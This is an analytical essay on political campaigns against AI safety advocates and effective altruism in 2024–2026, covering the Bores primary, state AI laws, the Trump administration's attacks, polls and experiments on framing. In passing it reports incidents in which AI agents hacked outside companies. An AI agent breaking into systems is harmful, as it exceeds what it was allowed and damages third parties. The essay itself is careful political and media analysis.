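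In January, between those two attacks, Think Big PAC, the Leading the Future affiliate that ran these advertisements, spent $326,000 on one about a different subject, City & State (2026) reported. It accused Bores of making money from technology for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Bores said he had never worked on Palantir's ICE contract and had quit the company because of it, and his campaign sent a letter demanding that the group stop. The advertisement didn't mention that Lonsdale, one of the super PAC's founding donors, had co-founded Palantir.

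Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders, explained how it had picked the subject in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). He called ICE "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and said his group would run whatever campaign was "most effective". His remark suggests that the group also used the Bankman-Fried material because it thought the material would work on Manhattan Democrats. Its use of the material isn't evidence that it had concluded that effective altruists were dangerous.

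None of the advertisements that reporters quoted used the words "cult" or "doomer". Most voters would not have known what effective altruism was, but many had heard of Bankman-Fried. Vlasto was more explicit with reporters. In *AI tried to bury this politician*, he told Nguyen (2026) that Bores was "bought and sold by Anthropic", its investors and "the Effective Altruist community". Fortune (2026) reported that an advertisement during a televised debate in June shortened this to "bought and sold" by corporate interests.

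Rival candidates made the charge too. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, told Bores that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Anthropic did provide money, but most of it came after the attacks. When Public First's Democratic arm made its first purchase for Bores in February, worth $450,000, his opponents had already spent $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Bores had passed RAISE before any of this, so the spending can't have influenced his position on it, though it could have made him grateful, which is the usual worry about large donors.

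His other supporters don't fit the description of a front for Anthropic. A committee funded by the American Association of University Professors and other progressive groups spent $250,000 on videos for him, Wimbish reported in The American Prospect. Employees of OpenAI gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him, according to Mission Local, even though their company's president was paying for the attacks.

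Bores's side used the billionaire charge just as freely. One of the union-backed videos accused "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors" of trying to buy the seat. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) presented the race as a test of whether politicians could check AI at all. In a very Democratic district, a connection to Trump was probably the more damaging accusation.

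Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won 39 per cent of the vote. By Rogelberg's count, pro-safety super PACs spent $19 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts spending for Bores at about $13 million, but counts only the Public First network. Lasher had the retiring congressman's endorsement and $10 million from a group backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

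The evidence weakly suggests that the attacks on Bores did not work. He had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Nathan Calvin, the former lobbyist for SB 1047 and by then general counsel of Encode AI. A May poll by Emerson College put him two points behind Lasher. Bores's campaign told Nguyen that its internal polling found more support for him among voters who had received negative information about him. Calvin and the campaign were both partisan, and voters who notice attack advertisements may differ from those who don't. Still, the Emerson poll supports their account that he had become a serious contender during months of attacks.

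The result was also not a vote against AI regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Lasher had co-sponsored RAISE, and Carson had said before the election that his side would "win either way". AI also did not matter much to most voters. Rogelberg cited a Blue Rose Research survey in which it ranked 29th of 39 issues. On the same day in Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after campaigning against AI super PACs. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

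### SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 beside SB 1047

Three states passed AI laws in ten months, with support from some of the same people who had backed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and the later California law, and Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, went on to endorse further California legislation on AI. This is some reason to doubt that describing SB 1047's backers as rich fanatics helped to sink it.

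The legislation had changed, however. SB 53 drops SB 1047's audits and its ban on dangerous releases, and gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours.

RAISE kept the 72-hour reporting deadline. Brown and colleagues write that the act requires large developers to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks, meaning those that could injure more than 50 people. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. SB 1047's maximum would have been at least $10 million for any newly trained model it covered. The revenue test also addresses the complaint about start-ups more clearly than SB 1047's thresholds did.

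SB 315 is a partial exception to this easing of requirements because it restores SB 1047's yearly outside audits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo such audits, starting in 2028.

Press descriptions of the backers changed too. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage that Pixel Envy quotes, still traced state AI policies to nonprofits "tied to the effective-altruism movement" and explained that opponents call them "doomers". But the reports on Bores's race by Axios, NOTUS, Rogelberg and Brown and colleagues never mention effective altruism. They present a fight between two groups of technology companies, with Anthropic in the role Moskovitz had in 2024. These reports still focus on political strategy, though they no longer describe a sect, and they explain the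 law little better than the earlier coverage did. Brown and colleagues give RAISE's contents two sentences in a long article about its author's opponents and allies.

The order of events further weakens the comparison. Newsom signed SB 53 before the Examiner's stories and before Sacks's post about the Doomer Industrial Complex. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in the same month the first advertisement against Bores appeared. Only the Illinois law came after the Bull Moose report and the Manhattan primary, and a single law in a heavily Democratic state is weak evidence of how a Republican campaign against effective altruism affects legislators.

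AI models had become more capable since 2024, and Newsom had publicly promised to return to AI regulation. Companies already complying with California's SB 53 also had less to lose from a similar law in New York. Any of these changes could have helped the later bills pass despite hostile coverage of their backers.

Adjusting for the laws' lighter requirements would not isolate the effect of framing either. Sponsors may have asked for less because the attacks of 2024 made them expect a fight, in which case the coverage affected the text of SB 53 rather than the vote. Or they may have been responding to specific objections in Newsom's veto message, Lofgren's letter and Anthropic's requests. Telling these explanations apart would require drafts or testimony from the people who wrote the bills, or an experiment in which readers judge the same bill after reading different descriptions of its backers.

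## September to December 2026: the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism

Until September 2026, the accusations against AI safety's funders came mainly from reporters, investors and political groups, and David Sacks was the best-known person in government making them. That month, the Pentagon and several of the president's allies began making them too, and attacked effective altruism by name. Soon afterwards, they attacked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the movement's supposed founders.

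### From a resignation to "Americanism"

In the spring the administration had taken the danger more seriously. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model worried the White House enough in May that officials considered overseeing frontier models before their release, with a 90-day review. Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in frontier AI, and Trump weakened the plan. By September Sacks had left the White House but co-chaired the president's science council, where people who had called AI safety a cult for years could now make that charge to the president directly. Its members included Marc Andreessen, who had called AI risk a cult in 2023, and David Friedberg, who hosts the All-In podcast with Sacks.

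Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in the second week of September. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that he accused the company of "gambling with our lives" and said the people building the technology sincerely believed it could kill everyone. The All-In hosts spent much of their next episode portraying the uproar as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign.

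Around 12 September, Amodei published a long essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a slowdown, after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies. An orchestrated campaign would have had to include Anthropic's main competitors, among them Altman, even though OpenAI's president was financing Leading the Future.

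On Monday 14 September, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview at the All-In Summit. "The robots will not be taking over," he said, and called the whole thing a hoax. On social media he compared fears of AI to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments, according to Scribner. By the next day the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, had told Fox News that the movement and the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks revived his phrase from the previous year, the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

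Trump and Michael were making different accusations, since people who invent a hoax know it is false, while followers of an ideology believe it. Coxon's resignation is some evidence against a hoax, because people don't usually give up a job at a leading AI company for a story they know is untrue, but it is not evidence that he was right.

Forlini also quotes the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". His complaint is about who gets to tell the military what to do, and an official who was terrified of runaway AI could also make it.

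The administration's policy argument was that a slowdown would let China catch up. This is a serious objection if only American companies slow down. It is weaker against an agreement that includes China, though such an agreement would need a way for each side to check that the other was complying. The Pentagon's slogan doesn't address either kind of slowdown.

The language got harsher in the autumn. By 9 October, the president was calling people who held out against AI "the enemy", according to *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

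### The memo about Amodei

In the week of 21 September, a memo on effective altruism began circulating inside the White House. Axios obtained it, and Curi and Caputo (2026) described it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. They attributed it to an unnamed Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House. The memo is therefore good evidence of what one adviser wanted officials to think, but weaker evidence of what the administration had decided.

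According to Curi and Caputo, the memo presents effective altruism as a fringe, cultish collective out of touch with mainstream America. Its author writes that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and also claims that it puts future people before the living and possible machine minds before Americans. The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, though its author doesn't directly tie the more exotic causes to Amodei.

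Some of this has a basis. Malaria nets mostly go to foreigners, some effective altruists worry about shrimp, and longtermists count people who haven't been born. Valuing a foreigner's life as much as an American's isn't the same as valuing it more, but the author could reply that the money ends up abroad either way, because lives are cheaper to save there. That is a fair subject for debate in philanthropy, but it doesn't help an official judge whether AI agents will go on breaking into companies. The line about future people fits the dispute particularly badly, since Coxon was talking about the deaths of people who are alive now.

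The memo also lists Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network. Under the label "The Anthropic knot", it cites her marriage to Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy. Curi and Caputo wrongly describe Open Philanthropy as "dedicated to AI safety", since most of its money went to other causes.

Anthropic's leaders deny belonging to the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the document setting out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he isn't a member.

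These denials don't fully answer the accusation, because they address what the Amodeis call themselves, while the memo is about who knew, married and funded whom. Many of those ties are real, including the early investment from Dustin Moskovitz. Someone can take part in a movement early on and reject the label later, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep its distance because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the memo goes too far in placing Dario Amodei at the movement's foundation. The usual history, which Forlini follows, names Toby Ord and William MacAskill as the founders.

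Some of the hostility had little to do with AI. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates considered Amodei an easy foil because of his politics as well as his focus on safety. Months earlier, when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting with the president, officials had advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. The people running the attack seem to have picked material that would work on their audience, as with the advertisements against Alex Bores.

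### How reporters and commentators handled the charge

Axios, Semafor and Fortune mostly reported the attack as politics. Scribner's article, published on 15 September, called effective altruism Trump's new "bogeyman" and explained what the movement was. Scribner gave the administration's reason for opposing it but did not name any bill that the movement's supporters wanted or that Trump opposed, so readers could not tell from the article what the law might require.

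Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), a Semafor exclusive, focused on the tactic itself. Under the headline, though, Semafor described effective altruists as people "who focus on reducing harm from the tech". That leaves out everyone in the movement who works on malaria or farm animals. It also equates effective altruism with AI safety, which is the assumption the Pentagon's slogan depends on.

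Forlini's article in Fortune went furthest in explaining the motive, saying that for Trump and other opponents of regulation, culture-war rhetoric had become a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. This is plausible, and the memo that Axios published the next day shows that at least one adviser was working on the rhetoric deliberately. But this explanation is a claim about purpose, and it needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that safety advocates want to enrich their friends. Trump may sincerely think that the danger is invented and that the people who talk about it are strange.

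Forlini also cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70 per cent were left-leaning, 69 per cent were men and 75 per cent were white, with an average age of 32. These figures help to explain why the movement makes a convenient target for Republicans, but they have no bearing on the risk from AI.

Like most reports of an attack, Curi and Caputo's article repeated some of it. They wrote that critics had "called out its obsession with AI safety", wording that implies the obsession is real. They also quoted an anonymous Democratic donor who called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous". They disclosed that the donor had invested in an AI company, whereas several newspapers in 2024 made no such disclosure about opponents of SB 1047. But they gave no reason for the donor's opinion, so the quotation adds another insult to those in the memo.

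Basu's article examined the other side's connections, which had been rare in 2024. Besides the seats on the science council, it reports that Chamath Palihapitiya, a third All-In host, was on the list of names for a new post of AI czar, and that Sacks had given his blessing to the super PAC campaign against candidates who favour tougher rules. This is the same kind of story that Politico told about Horizon fellows in 2023, with investors in place of effective altruists. Access alone proves little in both cases, but the 90-day review is better evidence than most because the plan was weakened after an objection. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, replied that Trump listened to a variety of experts and that his openness to technology leaders had widened America's lead.

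Other writers adopted the charge. In the Washington Examiner, Lowe Doescher's *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (2026) sided with the president against the "doomers". According to the article's summary, Democrats "marched in lockstep behind the leaders of the nation's frontier AI labs". The lab leaders did ask for a slowdown, but this description makes the worry sound specific to Democrats. Steve Bannon and other Trump loyalists had called for strict AI rules in May, and in September most Trump voters told pollsters that they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

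Not everyone on the right supported the administration. In 2023 The New American had retold Politico's reports with a warning about an "authoritarian playbook". In October 2026 the same magazine ran Kyrylenko's article, which criticized the president and argued that technological ambitions don't override constitutional rights. Both times, the magazine feared that the government would use attitudes toward AI to gain power, through fear of the technology in 2023 and through its promotion in 2026.

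### The critics on the left

Several left-wing writers attacked effective altruism that autumn without siding with the administration. Émile Torres, a philosopher and longtime critic who once worked among existential risk researchers, used the word "cult" more freely than any official did. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, published on 18 September, Torres (2026) called the movement "a dangerous cult" and Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Torres worried that a sale of Anthropic's shares would send billions of dollars to effective altruist causes.

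Torres cites the movement's conduct, which is the right kind of evidence for such a claim. MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried to get rich in order to give. Members praised Bankman-Fried's modest life while he was living in a $35 million penthouse. The organisation above the Centre for Effective Altruism bought a mansion in Oxfordshire for what Torres puts at $18.5 million, and most of the movement learned of it only after Torres tweeted about it. These are good reasons to distrust the movement's leaders with money, but they are weaker evidence of a cult, because plenty of ordinary charities have had extravagant leaders who hid things from donors. Someone could also accept every item and still want the laboratories to slow down.

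*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in The New Republic on 12 October, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The idea of earning a fortune in order to give it away does make large fortunes easier to defend. But the theory does not explain why Andreessen and Sacks, who belong to the same elite, have spent years attacking effective altruism, or why Moskovitz has given away billions. Gyauch-Lewis also described the Pentagon's post as "seemingly unprompted", but it came within days of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, and the president had just called the danger a hoax.

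*Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Hauser, 2026), published in The American Prospect on 25 November, made the most useful of these arguments because it starts from what safety advocates say they believe. Hauser works with the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinizes the executive branch. He argued that people facing a real catastrophe stop asking for precise remedies. Patients accept chemotherapy although it damages healthy cells, and in 1812 the Russians burned their own food supplies to starve Napoleon's army. If advocates and their effective altruist funders really expect AI could end humanity, he wrote, they should accept policies they would otherwise dislike.

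Trump complained that these people exaggerate the danger, while Hauser complained that they don't act as if they believe in it. Hauser's argument works as a test of sincerity only if the policy they oppose would reduce the risk, as chemotherapy shrinks a tumour. If an advocate rejects a measure because it would harm the economy, Hauser can fairly question their priorities. But someone who is frightened of AI might also reject it because it would push AI development abroad or because Congress would never pass it.

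Critics on the left shared some of the White House's vocabulary but disagreed with it about what should follow. Hauser wanted safety advocates to go further, while Torres wanted the movement to receive less money and trust. Trump treated the movement's faults as a reason to build AI faster, but nothing in the case against MacAskill's spending supports that conclusion.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

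The memo and Torres both treat Anthropic, its old funders and the safety advocates more or less as a single group. But on 16 October Politico published a confidential federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates criticized it as weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The Next Web set out the objections to the bill in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators could have tested models without a licence. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

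Anthropic had already shown a preference for narrow government powers in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. A court that must find an *imminent* catastrophe before stopping a release will seldom stop one, because the evidence usually arrives late. Many safety advocates want the government to act earlier. They had also spent two years winning state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a federal law that overrode any of them would have undone some of that work.

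If Anthropic and the advocates had been acting under common direction, they would probably have settled these differences before the bill reached Congress, or at least kept quiet about them afterwards. The public quarrel is fairly good evidence that neither speaks for the other, and Coxon's resignation also suggests this. The two could still be allies, since allies often quarrel over drafts and both wanted a federal law on catastrophic risk. The episode also reveals little about the funders, because a grantmaker can support advocates who dislike a bill while its staff are friendly with the company that wrote it.

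The leak adds to the evidence from that letter on the charge of profit. Anthropic again wanted lighter rules than the advocates did, which looks more like a regulated company's ordinary wish to limit oversight than a plan to shut out competitors. That is also self-interest, and a reason for legislators to read the text closely, but it is not the kind Sacks and Andreessen described.

### What the polls could measure

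Politico published the best-known poll of the period on 16 September. Public First, a London firm that shares its name with Brad Carson's political network, questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk "significant" and 26 per cent called it moderate. These add up to the 63 per cent reported in headlines. The combined figure was 70 per cent among Harris voters and 60 per cent among Trump voters.

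Forlini used this figure to suggest that the campaign had backfired, writing that anti-AI sentiment "seems to have *grown*" since the administration began it. One poll can't show growth without an earlier answer to the same question. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported the nearest earlier poll, in which 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed from 29 May to 3 June thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. That poll was by a different pollster, sampled a different population and asked what was likely. A person who sees a "moderate" risk may well think the event unlikely, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure a change in opinion.

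The timing is an even bigger problem. The interviews started on 13 September, the day before Trump telephoned Huang, and ended on the 15th, when the Pentagon's post had only just appeared. Some people answered before the campaign began, and most of the others had probably not heard of it.

Even perfect polls in August and October would not have shown what caused a change in public concern. In the same few weeks, a researcher resigned with a warning about extinction, the heads of rival companies asked for a slowdown, and the public learned that AI agents were hacking companies, all of which would tend to raise concern. Suppose, hypothetically, that these events alone would have raised the share of people who saw at least a moderate risk from 55 to 68 per cent, but the attacks on effective altruism held it to 63. The polls would show concern rising, even though the campaign had kept it five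 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

Later polls have the same limitation. The main ones are YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an AP-NORC survey that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

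| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, from Jain | 29 May–3 June | 27% of voters think human extinction because of AI is likely |
| Politico, from The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
| YouGov | 18–21 September | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | 73% are concerned about a potential threat to human survival |
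| AP-NORC, from Ortutay and Sanders | Published 8 October | 64% say AI is developing too fast |

Basu reported that people inside the AI companies feared warnings about catastrophe would come to sound anti-Trump. Politico's poll found a gap of 10 points between Harris and Trump voters, and YouGov's, a few days later, found a gap of 24 points between Democrats and Republicans. The difference doesn't show that the campaign was turning Republicans against the whole subject, because the polls used different questions and one grouped people by vote, the other by party. In Politico's poll, the most alarmed answer, "almost certain", was equally common among Harris and Trump voters.

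Wording also affected answers about policy. When Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing AI because it was already "good enough" and continuing for its benefits, 48 per cent chose the pause and 31 per cent continuing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey from the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, though many people could have given both answers.

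Few voters treat AI as a priority, even among those who believe in the danger. Only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so nearly everyone who expected the catastrophe was more concerned about something else. Landymore's headline about a "terrified" majority goes well beyond what respondents told Politico's pollsters.

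None of the polls published between September and early December appears to have asked about effective altruism by name. Politico's survey came closest, with a question about the AI leaders who warn that their technology could kill people. About half of respondents thought these leaders believed their own warnings, and 26 per cent thought they were trying to make their products look more powerful. That is some evidence that the "hoax" claim had not persuaded most people by 15 September, but the question was about company executives and marketing. It did not cover Moskovitz's grants, the advisers in Congress, or whether either would make respondents think less of a bill.

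## Experiments on cult labels, funding disclosure and warnings about AI

No published experiment appears to have given readers the same report on an AI bill with and without religious language about its backers, so the effect of that language on how people judge a bill is untested.

Other research has tested policy preferences and ways of communicating about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests whether people prefer rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and whether they prefer international rules to national ones. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, an Oxford master's study of 1,200 Americans, compared emotional appeals in warnings about extinction. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2021) describes tests of metaphors, values and issue frames for groups that want AI to serve the public interest. In *If trying to communicate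 about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Stories with an identifiable victim raised concern more than those based on statistics.

These studies test messages about AI or its regulation, whereas sect framing is about the people asking for that regulation. The nearest evidence on the effects of such framing comes from research on religion, political news and medical trials.

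### The same treatment under three names

In 1992 the psychologist Jeffrey Pfeifer published *The Psychological Framing of Cults*, an experiment in which undergraduates read about a young man who joined a group and went to its training facility. He had little contact with friends or family there, and his companions seldom left him alone and made him feel guilty if he questioned them. All the students read the same account, except that the group was either the Marines, a Catholic seminary or the Moonies, a nickname for followers of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. Students judged the treatment more harshly when the Moonies ran the facility, and they were more likely to call it brainwashing.

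So people judge the same conduct differently depending on who they think is responsible. The students weren't necessarily being unfair, since they may have relied on facts about Marines and Moonies that the story left out, such as that a Marine's enlistment ends on a fixed date. Pfeifer also changed the name of the organisation, which is somewhat different from a reporter writing "cult" next to the name of a group the reader has never heard of.

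In *The Public Perception of "Cults" and "New Religious Movements"* (2006), the sociologist Paul Olson reported that Nebraskans he surveyed were much more hostile to "cults" than to "new religious movements", although scholars use the second term for many of the groups that newspapers call cults. The harsher tone of "cult" probably explains part of the difference. But the two terms may also have brought different groups to mind, such as one that committed mass suicide for "cult" and a storefront church for "new religious movement", in which case people were partly judging different groups. The label might have a smaller effect when applied to a named group such as the Center for AI Safety, because it can't change which group the reader is thinking about.

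Both studies support the claim that calling a group a cult lowers people's opinion of it. Neither measured opinion of a law that the group wanted. The label would presumably affect opinion of a law less, because readers have other reasons to like or dislike it. Suppose the word "cult" lowered approval of a bill's backers by 20 points, and a tenth of that effect carried over to the bill. Support for the bill would fall by two points, too little for any of the 2024 polls on SB 1047 to detect.

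This research is also hard to apply to SB 1047, because the hostile articles of summer 2024 mostly called the bill's backers doomers or extremists. No experiment like Pfeifer's or Olson's has tested "doomer". The word may affect readers as "cult" does, or they may take it as a joke about pessimists. The findings apply better to the New York Post's phrase "cult-like movement" and to the White House memo of September 2026.

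### Strategy coverage and cynicism

Nearly all the reporting on SB 1047, friendly or hostile, was partly strategy coverage. The research on this kind of coverage is larger and closer to the subject. *Spiral of Cynicism* (1997), by the communication scholars Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson, describes experiments on news about the 1991 Philadelphia mayoral race and the fight over health care reform a few years later. Over several days, some participants got stories about the politicians' tactics and others got stories about the issues. Those who got the stories about tactics came away more cynical about politicians' motives.

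Later studies mostly found the same, with some limits. *A Spiral of Cynicism for Some* (2001), by Nicholas Valentino and colleagues, found the damage concentrated among certain people, especially those without party loyalties. Claes de Vreese (2004) put a specially made report on the enlargement of the European Union into a Dutch news bulletin. Viewers of the strategy version were more cynical and had more negative associations with enlargement, but the effects had disappeared by a later test. Alon Zoizner's 2021 meta-analysis of such studies found that strategy coverage raises cynicism and reduces what people learn about the substance.

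De Vreese's result is the most relevant to a bill, because the dislike spread from the politicians to the policy. But the dislike faded, so any such effect on a Californian who read one article about Dustin Moskovitz's money in July 2024 was probably gone by the time Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in late September. It might have lasted in someone who read such an article every week.

The finding about learning fits reports such as Politico's from October 2023, which barely explained licensing. Readers who have learned little about a bill have little besides its backers to judge it by.

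It is harder to say which side the cynicism would have hurt. Strategy stories make everyone in a fight look calculating, including the venture capitalists and the members of Congress who took donations from Google. If readers of the SB 1047 coverage concluded that both sides were after money, support for the bill might not have changed. Religious language could work differently, because reporters applied it almost entirely to one side. None of the strategy experiments separates the effect of religious language from that of strategy framing.

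### Telling readers who paid

The clearest experiment on funding comes from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They varied the quality of the trial's design and whether the summary listed the funder as a drug company, as the National Institutes of Health, or not at all. The 269 doctors who replied could tell strong trials from weak ones. But compared with naming no funder, naming a company lowered the odds that they would rate a trial as rigorous by more than a third. It also made them less willing to prescribe the drug. They marked down well-designed company-funded trials about as much as poorly designed ones.

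Doctors have some reason to be suspicious of a company-funded trial even when its design looks good, because the summary leaves out a great deal, such as which results the company chose not to publish. Readers who discounted a funder's forecast about bioweapons would have been acting much like these doctors. Discounting SB 1047's 72-hour reporting duty would have been harder to justify, because a clause in a bill leaves out much less.

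An experiment on political advertising had a similar result. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015) that telling people who was behind an outside group's attack advertisement made it less effective. The experiment concerned candidates, not legislation, but it suggests that disclosing a side's backers hurts that side. This makes the uneven reporting of 2024 more serious, because readers who learned about the Center for AI Safety's funder but not about Fei-Fei Li's company would probably have discounted one side and trusted the other.

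Knowing who is behind a measure can also help people judge it. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing ballot measures on car insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters as they left the polls and reported in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) that those who knew little about the measures but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like the best-informed. The shortcut worked because the industry's interests were plain. It would have worked less well for SB 1047, since a voter would have had trouble judging the bill from the fact that Elon Musk supported it and Nancy Pelosi opposed it.

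If an experiment found that readers supported a bill less after learning about its funders, that alone would not show that the coverage had misled them, since they might have used the information sensibly. Finding the same effect from religious words would be stronger evidence, because "devotees" gives readers no more information about a bill than "supporters" does.

### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

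One charge in this coverage, made by Deborah Raji and others, is that talk of catastrophe distracts from the damage AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

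The catastrophic headlines raised participants' concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them much more to begin with. These results are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more fear of extinction leaves less concern for other problems.

The finding is easier to trust because Emma Hoes, one of the two researchers, doesn't seem to have wanted to help AI safety advocates. She called the existential danger "sci-fi doom" in a post quoted by *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. The researchers were also careful not to overstate the finding. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

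That does not rule out the version of the charge that Politico's critics cared about most, which concerns lawmakers. Survey respondents can be very worried about two things at once, but a committee with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them, as does an editor with only one reporter on the subject.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the charge as a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The argument depends very little on what the public feels. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it brings more hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second premise is that these effects draw attention from real harms today. Their reconstruction is stronger than most critics'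 own versions, although Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI rose steeply while people were talking about extinction. They find no evidence that the talk caused the rise, and their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. They also point out that money attracted by hype could fund work on present harms as well as future ones. Hoes and Gilardi's study of headlines doesn't test these claims. A test of the claim about politicians would have to compare what legislatures did about, say, biased lending software before and after the extinction warnings of 2023, and rule out the other reasons that such bills stall.

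The experiments make it unlikely that the campaign for SB 1047 reduced Californians' concern about deepfakes or discrimination. They provide little evidence about whether California would have passed a stronger law on those subjects if Scott Wiener had spent 2024 on one instead.

Making people more worried about AI does not seem to be enough to change their opinions about policy. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at various dates from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

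### What campaigners have tested

Advocates have run their own experiments. In spring 2026 Andrew Ng, who had opposed SB 1047, complained in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* about organisations that survey people to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cited a large study by a British group, which found that warnings of extinction largely failed while messages about warfare and the environment did better. He credited the tip to AI Panic, the newsletter of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose phrase David Sacks had adapted into "Doomer Industrial Complex".

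The study is very probably a trial that Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, ran in March 2026. Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a listing of the newsletter's issues, gives the study's title as "Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?", which is the question the lab set out to answer. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post by a technology founder who wants the AI safety movement to change its message, the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

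Those scores seem to rank the messages against the most effective one, so the 14 doesn't mean that the warning moved 14 per cent of people or that the other 86 per cent disbelieved it. The lab measured whether people would act, and someone can think extinction quite possible and still see no point in signing a petition about it. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which may explain the ranking, since a data centre that drains the local water supply gives people somebody to be angry with.

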